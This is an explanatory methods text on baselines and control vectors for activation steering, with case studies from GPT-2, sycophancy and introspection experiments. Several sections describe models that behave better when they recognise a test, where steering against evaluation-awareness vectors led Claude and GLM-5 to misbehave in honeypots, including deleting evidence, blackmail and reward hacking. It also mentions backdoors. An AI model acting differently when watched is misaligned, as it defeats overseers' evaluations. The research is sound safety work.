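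## Which random or unrelated vectors make a fair comparison

A uniformly random direction in thousands of dimensions overlaps very little with the directions a model uses, so nearly any vector made from real text is likely to affect the model more. If the upset-user vector $v$ makes replies gentler than random vectors do, the only reason may be that $v$ came from real activations. To test this, the researcher needs comparison vectors that share more of $v$'s properties.

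### Four kinds of comparison vector

She rescales every comparison vector to the length of $v$, so that only the directions differ.

Random vectors drawn evenly from all directions test whether any push of the same length as the steering vector would have the same effect. Some steering vectors fail even this test. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues steered 16 models to try to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. One direction, built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models with probes, worked no better than random directions. This is strong evidence that the direction doesn't control the backdoors, however well it detects them.

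Covariance-matched vectors test whether any push would work if it lay along directions in which activations normally vary. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes that variation: along a unit vector $u$, the variance of the activations is $u^\top\Sigma u$. To draw a vector with the same covariance, she takes $n$ ordinary activations $h_i$ with mean $\bar h$, draws $n$ independent standard normal numbers $z_i$, and computes

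$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,(h_i-\bar h).$$

Shuffled-label vectors test the method that produced $v$ by applying it to random labels. She pools the upset and calm messages, splits them at random into two sets of $n$, and subtracts one set's mean activation from the other's. The squared length of the result averages $2/n$ times the total variance. With 300 messages in each set, the vector is about 8% as long as the typical distance between an activation and the overall mean. If $v$ is half as long as that distance, it is about six times as long as a shuffled vector, so the two kinds of message really do differ. Rescaled to the length of $v$, the shuffled vectors are nearly the same as covariance-matched vectors drawn from her own messages.

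A plain shuffle usually puts more of the upset messages in one set than in the other. Rescaling magnifies this imbalance, and in this example the shuffled vectors would typically have a cosine with $v$ of at least 0.25 in absolute value. She can avoid most of this by putting half of the upset messages and half of the calm ones in each set.

Control vectors test whether any meaningful contrast would work. She might use the same recipe on messages about cooking and messages about travel.

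| Comparison vector | Rival explanation | What it shows if $v$ has a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly random | Any push of this length makes replies gentler | The direction of the push matters |
| Covariance-matched | Any push along directions in which activations normally vary does so | $v$ does more than a typical direction of that kind |
| Shuffled labels | Any difference of means from these messages does so | The division into upset and calm messages matters |
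| Control vector | Any contrast between two kinds of text does so | This contrast matters more than unrelated ones |

A vector for informal wording could pass all four comparisons. To test that explanation, she needs a vector built from slangy and formal messages, all by calm writers. If that vector makes replies as gentle as $v$ does, she has no reason to prefer her own label.

### How much harder the other comparisons are

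For small pushes, the effects of evenly random vectors have a standard deviation of $\|v\|\,\|g\|/\sqrt d$, where $g$ again points in the direction that raises gentleness fastest. For covariance-matched vectors, it is about $\|v\|\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma g/\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$, where the trace $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the total variance. Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{\text{spread of covariance-matched effects}}{\text{spread of evenly random effects}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance along } g}{\text{average variance per dimension}}}.$$

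Suppose activations have 25 times as much variance along $g$ as along an average direction. The effects of covariance-matched vectors are then five times as spread out as those of uniformly random vectors. The vector with a cosine of 0.05 with $g$ was 3.2 standard deviations from the mean among uniformly random vectors, but it would be only 0.64 standard deviations from the mean among covariance-matched ones and would look ordinary.

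It can be even harder for $v$ to stand out from control vectors. If their cosines with $g$ vary as much as those between the 500 concept vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which have a standard deviation of 0.281, $v$ needs a cosine of about 0.56 with $g$ to stand out by two standard deviations. Control vectors with irrelevant labels should then often have sizeable effects too.

### Matching the variance that an ablation removes

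When the researcher steers, she sets the size of the push. When she ablates a direction, the size of the change depends on how much of the activation lies along it. Removing the unit direction $u$ from an activation $h$ means computing

$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot u)\,u,$$

which takes away $(h\cdot u)^2$ of the squared length. For an evenly random $u$, this averages $\|h\|^2/d$. With 4,096 dimensions, the ablation removes 1/4096 of the squared length on average, or 0.024%, and the model barely notices.

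Suppose that 0.5% of the squared length lies along $v$, about 20 times the average for a random direction. A random direction has about a six-in-a-million chance of removing that much from a given activation, so removing $v$ will almost certainly do more than removing any of her random directions. The same would be true of nearly any direction with real variance, including one for the message's length or topic. Beating this baseline is therefore almost no evidence that the effect has to do with being upset.

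The fair comparison is with directions that remove as much variance as $v$ does. She can construct them from the principal components of the activations, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. She draws a random unit vector $a$ from the space of the top components and another, $b$, from the space of the rest, and combines them:

$$u = \cos\theta\,a + \sin\theta\,b, \qquad \cos^2\theta = \frac{t-s_b}{s_a-s_b}.$$

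$t$ is the variance along $v$, and $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the variances along $a$ and $b$. The formula is exact because the two spaces are uncorrelated, and it works whenever $t$ lies between $s_a$ and $s_b$. If $a$ has 3% of the total variance, $b$ has 0.01% and $v$ has 0.5%, then $\cos^2\theta$ is 0.16. She can get as many matched directions as she needs by redrawing $a$ and $b$.

Her random vectors should match what her ablation removes. Activations usually have a mean well away from zero, so deleting the whole component along $v$ also deletes part of that mean. In that case she should match the average of $(h\cdot u)^2$, which means replacing the covariance matrix with the matrix of average products, computed without subtracting the mean. Alternatively, she can set the component along $v$ to its average value, which removes only the variance. Either way, she should measure the quantity she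 is matching on the messages she will use in the test.

Removing 20 evenly random directions at once may disrupt the model much less than removing $v$, even if $v$ has nothing to do with the user's mood. Both take away about 0.5% of the squared length, but removing the random directions weakens every signal slightly, while removing $v$ deletes nearly all of whatever lies along it.

### The dispute over reconstruction errors in GPT-2

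A dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, centred on the choice between evenly random and covariance-matched vectors. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in the smallest GPT-2 with SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. Gurnee called the errors pathological, and the finding puzzled people who worked on SAEs.

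Gurnee used random errors spread evenly across all directions and warned that real activations are not evenly spread. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with better-matched errors. Heimersheim and a colleague had already tried covariance matching, but they had pushed each activation towards a randomly generated one. This subtracts part of the original activation, which a push along an SAE feature, for example, need not do. Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two randomly generated activations. They also tried the difference between two real activations from other text.

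They measured each push by its KL divergence, a measure of how far the next-token probabilities move, averaged over about two million tokens. Most of the detailed comparisons were at layer 6. Three results matter for choosing a baseline:

- Pushes that subtracted the original activation had larger effects than those that did not.
- Covariance-matched pushes had larger effects than evenly random ones of the same length.
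- Differences between real activations had about the same effect as covariance-matched differences, so matching the covariance captured most of what was special about real activations, at least on average.

The SAE errors no longer looked pathological when compared with the new baselines. At layer 6, they changed the predictions about as much as covariance-matched errors did, although the comparison varied considerably between layers. Gurnee was right that SAE errors change the predictions more than random noise spread evenly across all directions, and Lee and Heimersheim reproduced that result. But other errors along directions in which activations vary also change the predictions more than such noise does.

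The better baseline also weakened a result in favour of SAEs. Steering along SAE features had changed the output more than steering along random directions, which researchers took as a sign of success. Lee and Heimersheim found that all the SAE features they tested passed this comparison. Against covariance-matched vectors, the outcome depended on the type of SAE and on how few features it used at a time, with sparser SAEs doing better. These results were averages, and the pattern was less clear for individual pushes.

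*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the SAE's error vector and more than 90% of its length. Random noise spread evenly across all directions is therefore a poor match for these errors. The rest of the error may be different in kind, and the paper suggests that the SAE itself introduces some of it.

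*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations step by step towards various targets and recorded the step at which the output changed fastest. This was around step 41 for real activations and their SAE reconstructions, and around step 52 for random targets. The reconstructions lagged slightly but systematically behind the real activations, which suggests that they lose some information. These results support Lee and Heimersheim's main point, but they don't explain why the size of the gap varies between layers.

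### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude

The choice of comparison vector matters more in safety testing. A model that recognises it is being tested (called evaluation awareness) may behave better than it would in real use. One way to check for this is to steer against vectors that seem to represent "this is a test" and see whether the model starts to misbehave.

Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the model's system card (2025) describes. The team chose 14 vectors, ten of which were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between activations on paired prompts. For example, one prompt might describe the assistant as undergoing testing and the other as having a conversation. The team steered against each vector at every token while the model responded to 100 honeypots, scenarios that offer it a chance to do something wrong,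 such as deleting evidence.

In over 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 said without steering that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved in none. Steering against any of the 14 vectors made such remarks less common. Steering against some of them also led to misbehaviour, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. As a baseline, the team steered with ten random SAE features of the same length as the targeted ones. These reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour.

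The ten zeros are good evidence against the idea that any strong push makes Sonnet 4.5 misbehave in these scenarios. Random SAE features are also a harder comparison than evenly random vectors, if results from GPT-2 carry over. The maximum of 8% to 9% is less impressive than it looks, because it came from the best of 14 vectors. If all 24 vectors had been equally likely to have the largest effect, one of the 14 would have had it 58% of the time.

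Stronger evidence is that several targeted vectors had an effect while no random feature did. If seven of the 14 caused misbehaviour, for instance, the chance that all seven would be targeted vectors by luck is about 1%. That calculation assumes the vectors are independent, but several of the features concern fiction and may resemble one another.

The baseline is a less suitable comparison for the four prompt-pair vectors because Anthropic multiplied them all by the same number, which left their lengths unequal, and built no control vectors from unrelated prompt pairs. The effect of steering also varied by test. It produced one or a few cases of misbehaviour on 50 prompts that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, and none on a test about financial crimes.

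Anthropic later repeated the exercise on Claude Opus 4.5. *Tim Hua's Shortform* points out that steering again made the model mention testing less often, but this time had little effect on misbehaviour.

In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compared four prompt-pair vectors with control vectors made the same way (system card, 2026). Two of the four used prompts from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests and then showed that steering could make it act as if it were deployed. The control vectors came from sentence pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Anthropic calls these controls random, but they come from meaningful contrasts, so they test a different rival explanation than uniformly random vectors would.

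The team steered at all layers with a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 is the average length of an activation in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength that didn't make the model's output odd or garbled. They scaled each vector by a single factor across all layers, so two vectors with the same strength in the middle layer could differ in strength near the end.

In automated audits, where another model tries to draw out bad behaviour, steering against the vector that contrasts testing with conversation moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with harmful requests or instructions. The other three targeted vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. In three scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero under every vector, so these scenarios could not show any difference between targeted and control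 vectors.

One of the four targeted vectors therefore had a clearly larger effect than the controls. This is reasonable evidence that the content of that vector's contrast matters in the audits, but weaker evidence that evaluation awareness in general restrains the model, since the other three vectors had similar labels and little effect. Anthropic also mentions that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the deployed model would also suspect a test when it encountered real misuse, and the steered model would behave worse than the deployed one.

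### The replication on GLM-5

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's Opus 4.6 experiment on GLM-5, a model whose weights are public, using the same blackmail scenario and again steering at all layers. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, which its publisher labels as AI-generated, summarises the results. It gives no blackmail rates for individual vectors, so the sizes of the effects remain uncertain.

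The team built one of its control vectors from two sentences about a woman placing a book on the top or the bottom shelf. According to Smith, this vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as one built from Hua and colleagues' prompts. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none, and the model often wrote that it was in an evaluation. The team also tested the model on mathematics and on calling software tools to check that steering had not badly damaged it. General damage is an unlikely explanation because steering in the two directions had opposite effects.

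Some effects did not grow steadily with steering strength. One vector made the model mention testing less often and also made it less likely to misbehave when it did not mention testing. If steering only removed a restraint that came from evaluation awareness, misbehaviour should not have fallen.

### Is the effect unspecific, or are the controls not neutral?

One reading of the GLM-5 result is that the targeted effect is not specific. Many meaningful contrasts can change the rate of blackmail, so the evaluation vector's effect is little evidence of evaluation awareness. The other is that the evaluation vector works as labelled, and the book vector is a bad control because it happens to affect the same thing. Smith leans towards the second reading and suggests that laboratories give unrelated control vectors lower priority because they are not neutral.

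Control vectors show how often the recipe produces such an effect when the label has nothing to do with the claim, so they don't need to be neutral. Suppose that an evaluation vector would raise the blackmail rate with probability 0.9 if evaluation awareness restrains the model, and that a fraction $q$ of unrelated vectors raise it as much. The likelihood ratio favoring this explanation over the explanation that any meaningful contrast can raise the rate is $0.9/q$. If one control in 20 matches the targeted vector, the ratio is 18. If half of them do, it is 1.8. Dropping the controls because they have effects would remove the only estimate of $q$.

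Still, the second reading may describe what happened inside GLM-5. The book vector changed how often the model mentioned being tested, and blackmail changed in the opposite direction, as one would expect if the vector unintentionally affected evaluation awareness. Vectors made from real text overlap enough to make such unintended effects common. The two shelf sentences also differ by only one word, so the difference between their activations may well be small, and scaling it up to a fixed length would magnify every effect of changing that word.

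The blackmail and the remarks about testing may also both depend on something else, such as how readily the model goes along with a scenario. Anthropic considered a similar explanation for Sonnet 4.5. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it, and the team suggested that steering had put it into a mode where it took every available action without considering the ethics. A book vector could put the model into that mode just as an evaluation vector could.

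*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives another reason not to expect a vector's label to predict all its effects. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. A comparison at one strength may therefore not hold at another, which fits the uneven effects on GLM-5. He also trained pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated one when added together. He was looking for such vectors, so these results don't show how common they are among differences of activations.

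For GLM-5, the steering results are at best weak evidence that evaluation awareness restrains blackmail, whichever reading is right, because a vector about shelves gave a similar result. According to Smith, the team still believes that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour in response to tests. They may be right, and the replication doesn't overturn the Opus 4.6 audits, where the controls had much smaller effects on a different model and test. But the number of controls now matters more, since a few sentence pairs could easily miss the ones that behave like the shelf vector.

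If a researcher tries five control vectors and none matches the targeted one, up to 45% of all such vectors might still match it, at 95% confidence. With 20 controls the limit is 14%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59. She should choose the sentence pairs before she sees any results, vary their subjects, and report the effect of each one separately.

She can also test whether a control works because it happens to overlap with the evaluation vector. She can remove the part of the book vector that lies along the evaluation vector, rescale what is left and steer again. If the overlap was responsible, the effect should shrink greatly. If the effect persists, the book vector must be affecting blackmail by some other route, or through a part of evaluation awareness that the evaluation vector doesn't capture.

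### Matching damage, and splitting a contrast into parts

Vectors of equal length can damage the model's abilities by different amounts. A commenter on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* expects future controls for this kind of steering to match the targeted vector's effect on performance. Such controls would help show whether the model misbehaves because it no longer suspects a test or because it reasons less well. Another commenter objected that the comparison would still involve only a weakened model. If the worst behaviour requires the model's full ability, an experiment that lowers that ability could miss the behaviour whichever vector it uses.

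When a targeted vector beats unrelated controls, the next step should be to compare it with its own parts. The commenter who tested a random vector against the one in *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* also noticed that the paired prompts differ both in who grades the answer and in whether correctness or overall quality earns a good grade. They wrote prompts for all four combinations and made one vector for each difference, removing from each the part it shared with the other.

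The table shows how much each measure changed between strengths of −0.3 and +0.3.

| Measure | Whole contrast | Script or person only | Correctness or quality only | Evenly random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of choosing a lethal action | +0.70 | +0.42 | +0.70 | −0.18 |
| Rate of leaking information | +0.58 | +0.08 | +0.54 | −0.46 |
| Reward-hacking gap | +27 | +22 | +5 | −3 |

Reward hacking increased mostly with the change of grader, while leaking increased mostly with the change in what the grader rewards. "Automated grading" is therefore a misleading label for the vector's effect on leaking, even if the effect is real. Another commenter asked for vectors contrasting top and bottom shelves here too, and the post's authors agreed they should add such baselines. Without them, nobody knows how many unrelated contrasts would also widen the reward-hacking gap by 20 points or more.

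## Separating a specific effect from a general one with control questions

Comparisons with random vectors and control vectors vary the direction but keep the test the same. A vector can have a larger effect than all of them and still do something much broader than its label suggests. Suppose a researcher adds $v$, asks the model "Is the user upset?", and finds that the rate of "yes" rises by 40 percentage points, while no other vector raises it by more than five. She then asks a control question, "Is the user left-handed?", and $v$ raises the rate of "yes" by 38 points. The effect is large and depends on the direction, but it has almost nothing to do with being upset.

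An effect is specific if it appears where the hypothesis says it should and not elsewhere. To measure specificity, she keeps the vector and changes the question. Let $\Delta_T(v)$ be the change that $v$ causes in the target answer, and $\Delta_C(v)$ the change in the answer to a control question, which should stay the same if her hypothesis is true. The specific part of the effect is

$$\Delta_T(v)-\Delta_C(v),$$

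which is only two points here. The size of the effect is the first term alone, and comparisons with other vectors usually concern only that term.

Which control question to use depends on the rival hypothesis. The question about left-handedness tests whether $v$ promotes "yes" in general. To test whether $v$ stands for upset people in general rather than an upset user, she could have a calm user paste in a story and ask whether its main character is upset.

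### A sycophancy vector that also reduced correct agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users whatever they say. Researchers often try to reduce it with a vector that points from agreement to disagreement, and count this as a success if the model then agrees less with users' opinions. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) points out that at least three hypotheses predict this result. The vector may reduce only deference to the user. It may increase disagreement with everything equally. Or it may act against all agreement, but some kinds of agreement may be harder to reduce than others.

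To tell them apart, Buchan wrote two contradictory claims on each of 25 topics, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round", or "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. In 20 trials per claim, Buchan prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer as a friend in casual conversation, presented the claim as the user's view, and asked for a yes or no. The vector was the difference between the mean activation before disagreement and the mean activation before agreement, taken at layer 8 on a subset of the topics.

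| Type of claim | Agreement without steering | Reduction with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides of topics where the model agreed with both | 93% | 89% |
| True factual claims | 96% | 14% |
| False factual claims | Under 6% | None |

The vector made the model less willing to agree that the Earth is round, which a vector for deference alone should not do. Testing only one side of each topic could not have shown this. Agreement with users' opinions would drop under all three hypotheses, so that drop has a likelihood ratio near 1. Adding false statements as a check would have given false reassurance, because agreement with them was already too low to drop further.

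Identifying sycophancy also requires testing both a claim and its reverse. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it disagreed about as often that movies are better than books. A one-sided test would have counted this stable preference as sycophancy.

Comparing the vector with random directions would not have exposed the problem either, because on a subset of the items the gap between the two kinds of agreement was 75 points for the vector and 7 for a random direction. The vector's side effect also depended on the prompt. At half the strength, it lowered agreement with true facts by only 3 points in the casual conversation, but by 30 points, from 100% to 70%, without that framing.

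### Control answers need room to change

Buchan rejects the second hypothesis, a uniform push towards disagreement, because two kinds of agreement that started at similar rates fell by very different amounts. This argument depends on whether agreement is measured as a rate or in log-odds. Steering changes a model's token scores, and the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is the log-odds of "yes", $L=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of "yes" when these are the only two answers. A claim that the model accepts 93% of the time has log-odds of 2.6, and one that it accepts 99.75% of the time has log-odds of 6, but the two rates are hard to tell apart in 20 trials. If a vector lowers both log-odds by 5, agreement falls to 8% for the first claim and 73% for the second.

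In Buchan's sweep over steering strengths, the results at full strength were 9% for the sycophantic claims and 72% for the true facts. A uniform push could produce a gap like this if the model was more confident in the facts. But at half strength, a uniform push would give 52% and 97%, and the actual results were 33% and 78%, so it is probably not the whole explanation. Measuring log-odds instead of counting answers would show how much of the gap a uniform push accounts for.

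The same problem affects any control question with an obvious answer. Adding 3 to the log-odds of "yes" raises its probability from 1.8% to 27% if the log-odds start at −4, but only from 0.005% to 0.09% if they start at −10. An experimenter who counts answers would see a large effect on the first question and none on the second, although the log-odds rose by the same amount. This matters for a series of experiments that depends almost entirely on why a model says "yes".

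### Asking Claude whether it notices an injected thought

In these experiments, a researcher adds a concept vector to a model's activations and asks whether the model notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) used this method to test whether Anthropic's Claude models have some introspective awareness, meaning that they can give reports of their internal states that are caused by those states and not just plausible.

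Lindsey made vectors for 50 words by recording the activations after "Tell me about {word}." and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection ran from just before that question through the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the model's answer was coherent, claimed a detection before any mention of the concept, and named the concept correctly.

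Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way up the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect one, which puts the true rate of such claims below about 3%. Random vectors had no effect until their length matched that of a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength that worked well for real concepts. Even then, they produced claims of detection in only 9 of 100 trials.

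The length of the added vector therefore does not explain the result, but evenly random vectors are an easy comparison, as they were in GPT-2. Lindsey also tried a harder comparison by subtracting concept vectors instead of adding them. A negated vector has no obvious meaning but lies along the same line as the original. At strength 4, negated vectors triggered detection about as well as the concept vectors did, and the words the model then named followed no pattern.

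### Four explanations and their predictions

At least four explanations could produce some of these results, and the published follow-ups supply experiments on which they disagree.

| Experiment | Model registers its own state and the concept | Steering raises "yes" to any question | Model registers an anomaly but not its content | Injected word leaks into the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey's question | "Yes", right word | "Yes" | "Yes", often wrong word | Right word |
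| Unrelated questions whose answer is "no" | No change | More "yes" | No change | No change |
| Which of ten sentences has the injection? | Above chance | Chance | Above chance | Chance |
| Wrong guesses about the concept | Related to it | Default words | Default words | Related to it |
| Picking the concept from a numbered list after steering stops | Above chance | Chance | Chance | Near chance |
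| Asking for any word, with no mention of thoughts | Injected word rarer | No prediction | As common as before | As common as before |

The second explanation alone can't account for the right word, and the fourth alone can't easily account for a claim of detection before the word appears. Together they can account for both, because steering can make the model say "yes" and the vector can then supply the word. Evidence for introspection therefore has to count against the combination as well as each explanation alone.

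One version of the fourth explanation is that the vector inclines the model to mention the word, and claiming a detection is the easiest way to do so. Lindsey tested this by telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which gave it another way to mention the word. The model still detected and named the injected concept in 18% of 50 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 10% to 31%, but the effect clearly did not disappear.

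### Does steering raise "yes" to everything?

Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the models normally answer with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. This rules out a general bias toward "yes" strong enough to change those answers. Because the test only counted answers, it does not rule out a weaker bias that raises the log-odds of "yes" equally on every question. Such a bias could change the answer to the question about thoughts without changing the answer to a question where "no" is more obvious.

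*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that injection shifted a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards "yes" about equally on target and control questions. It measured the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". After correction for the model's usual preference for "no", the model appeared to detect injections with 97% accuracy at the best setting. But the injection raised the measure by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 on control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999, so the "yes" answers are not evidence that this model detects anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same confound in the same model over the same grid of settings.

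Larger models behave differently. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen claimed a detection in 54% of coherent answers and Llama in 32%, with no false positives in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The injection hardly changed the answers to most of the obvious factual questions. They also applied the logit lens to these questions and found that at most layers steering favoured "no", if anything. This rules out a general push towards "yes" in these two models, even on the more sensitive logit scale.

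A steered model may still have a narrower bias toward agreeing with strange claims, and the prompt about injected thoughts is strange. Lederman and Mahowald therefore kept the prompt's wording but changed the claim. When they told Qwen that they could give it the feeling of having hands, the steered model reported that feeling in 29% of coherent answers at one good setting. It also agreed in 16% of answers to another prompt that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. The original question about injected thoughts produced more "yes" answers than either of these, which is evidence of some sensitivity to the injection. But much of the raw detection rate may come from the strange framing, an effect that questions about penguins or the Great Wall of China could not reveal.

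Another of their control questions misled them at first. They showed Qwen a transcript in which a researcher questions another model, and asked whether that model had received an injection. At many layers the steered Qwen said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, which counts against introspection there. At early layers it said "yes" much more often about itself, and in an earlier version of the paper they interpreted this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. But the transcript had also made the prompt longer. When they wrote an equally long prompt about Qwen itself, the rate of "yes" answers was also low, so they withdrew the interpretation. When a control question differs from the target question in two ways, either difference could explain the result, as with a badly matched pair of texts.

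### Questions that a "yes" cannot answer

Asking a question that can't be answered "yes" avoids the problem altogether. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept into the activations of one, and asked the model which one. They moved the injection through all ten positions while keeping the text constant, which cancelled any preference for a particular number. At the best setting, the model was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after roughly the first ten of the model's 32 layers.

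The same model therefore fails the yes-or-no test but passes the one that looks harder. Because the answer to the second test is a number, neither a general push towards "yes" nor a leaking word can explain the pass. But the model can pass without identifying the injected concept, as long as something about one sentence stands out, so the result doesn't favour the first explanation over the third.

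*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added the option "none" and used single tokens instead of sentences. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, three models from different families found the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, and correctly chose "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without an injection. These figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the team had kept the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. When the team injected norm-matched random directions, the models did worse than chance. Writing the concept's name at the position instead of injecting it also helped little.

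### Apples, and the timing of wrong guesses

If a model detects an injected concept but can't identify it, its wrong guesses should not depend on the concept. Lederman and Mahowald found that 75% of Qwen3-235B's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Qwen's remaining guesses were still more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. This fits a model that detects the injection and falls back on a default word.

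Qwen's correct guesses also came later than its wrong ones. The wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its answer, while the correct ones appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35. If the model recognised the concept at the moment of detection, the right word should take no longer to appear than a wrong one. The delay makes more sense if steering gradually pushes the text towards the concept as the model writes.

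To test this, they stopped steering at the end of the prompt. Qwen claimed to detect injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. For injections between layers 20 and 40, there was no significant difference in how often it mentioned the concept. Continued steering is therefore a good explanation for the correct mentions at late layers but a poor one at the earlier layers.

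Replacing "Ok." with the concept word (such as "Bread.") in the model's own earlier reply raised correct naming by up to 18 points and detection by up to 11. Naming gained more than detection at every layer. The two abilities are evidently distinct, although the gain in detection suggests that they are not fully independent.

### Recovering the concept after steering has stopped

Other experiments show that information about the concept does survive. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, whose text was fixed, then switched the steering off before asking their question. The model wrote nothing while it was steered, so it could not infer the injection from its own writing.

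With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. After the model read a document explaining how it might have access to its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Norm-matched noise had almost no effect, and on questions with obvious answers the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Those questions are a weak control, because a rise as large as the main effect, about 4.4 in log-odds, would take a "yes" from 0.001% to less than 0.1%. Questions that the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, were more informative. On these the probability changed by up to 26 points, and under several prompts it changed more than it did on the introspection question.

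Asking the model which of nine concepts had been injected gave much stronger evidence. The model answered with a number from a list in shuffled order, so a tendency to say the injected word could not help it. The team measured the mutual information between the concept and the answer, which is how much seeing the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the concept. The maximum was $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. Reading the answers from a late layer, they found 1.66 bits under the best of 24 prompts and 1.05 bits with the explanatory document. The model nearly always identified "programming" correctly but never "cats" or "bread".

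Neither generic noise nor a push towards "yes" can carry information about the concept. Still, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that a trace of the concept may persist and make "death" seem the most fitting item on the list, without the model detecting that it was inserted. Detection was no better than chance under the prompt with the most information about the concept, as one would expect if detecting the insertion and identifying the concept rely on different things.

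Experimenters can also measure leakage directly with a control question. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave six models that accept images a blank grey picture and injected one of 150 concepts. Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought and named it with the exact word in 31% of trials. When asked under the same injection for the first word that came to mind, with no mention of thoughts, it gave the injected word in 3% of trials. Random directions produced no detections, and 972 trials without an injection produced three false alarms.

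This tenfold difference is good evidence that ordinary leakage doesn't explain Gemma's answers, though its size may depend on the wording of the request. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen3-235B, without steering, had a 97% probability of saying "apple" when told to name a word, but a 2% probability when told to name the first word that came to mind. A different request might have made Gemma more likely to name the injected concept.

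None of the other five models showed such an advantage. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections but named the concept in only 3% of them, compared with 9% when it was asked for any word. Even Gemma's rate of detecting and naming the concept fell from 35% to 3% when the picture showed an unrelated object, using a slightly more lenient match for the word.

### The circuit in Gemma

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the source of the 500 concept vectors discussed earlier, traces Gemma3-27B's claims of detection to a two-stage circuit. Features in the layers just after the injection respond more strongly as the injection gets stronger, and different features respond to different directions. These features suppress "gate" features in later layers, which otherwise promote the answer "no".

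The team tested this by resetting the top 200 gate features to their values without an injection, which lowered detection from 40% to 10%. Copying these features' values from steered runs into unsteered ones produced claims of detection in up to 25% of trials. Intervening on the 200 features that most strongly promoted "yes" made no noticeable difference. The injection therefore works mainly by removing the model's tendency to answer "no" rather than by promoting "yes".

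A single linear direction that pushes the model toward answering "yes" cannot fully explain why it detects some concept vectors. If detection depended only on how far a vector points along that direction, then whenever the difference between two concept vectors, $a-b$, triggered detection, its opposite, $b-a$, would not. But among 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, both differences triggered detection in 23% of cases. One direction does still account for a good part of the variation between concepts.

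Evidence from the circuit also suggests that the model uses separate mechanisms to detect and name concepts. When the team reset the gates and made the model begin its answer by claiming detection, the model still named the right concept 46% of the time, compared with 58% before. The model detected injections most often in the middle layers, while its naming kept improving towards the later layers.

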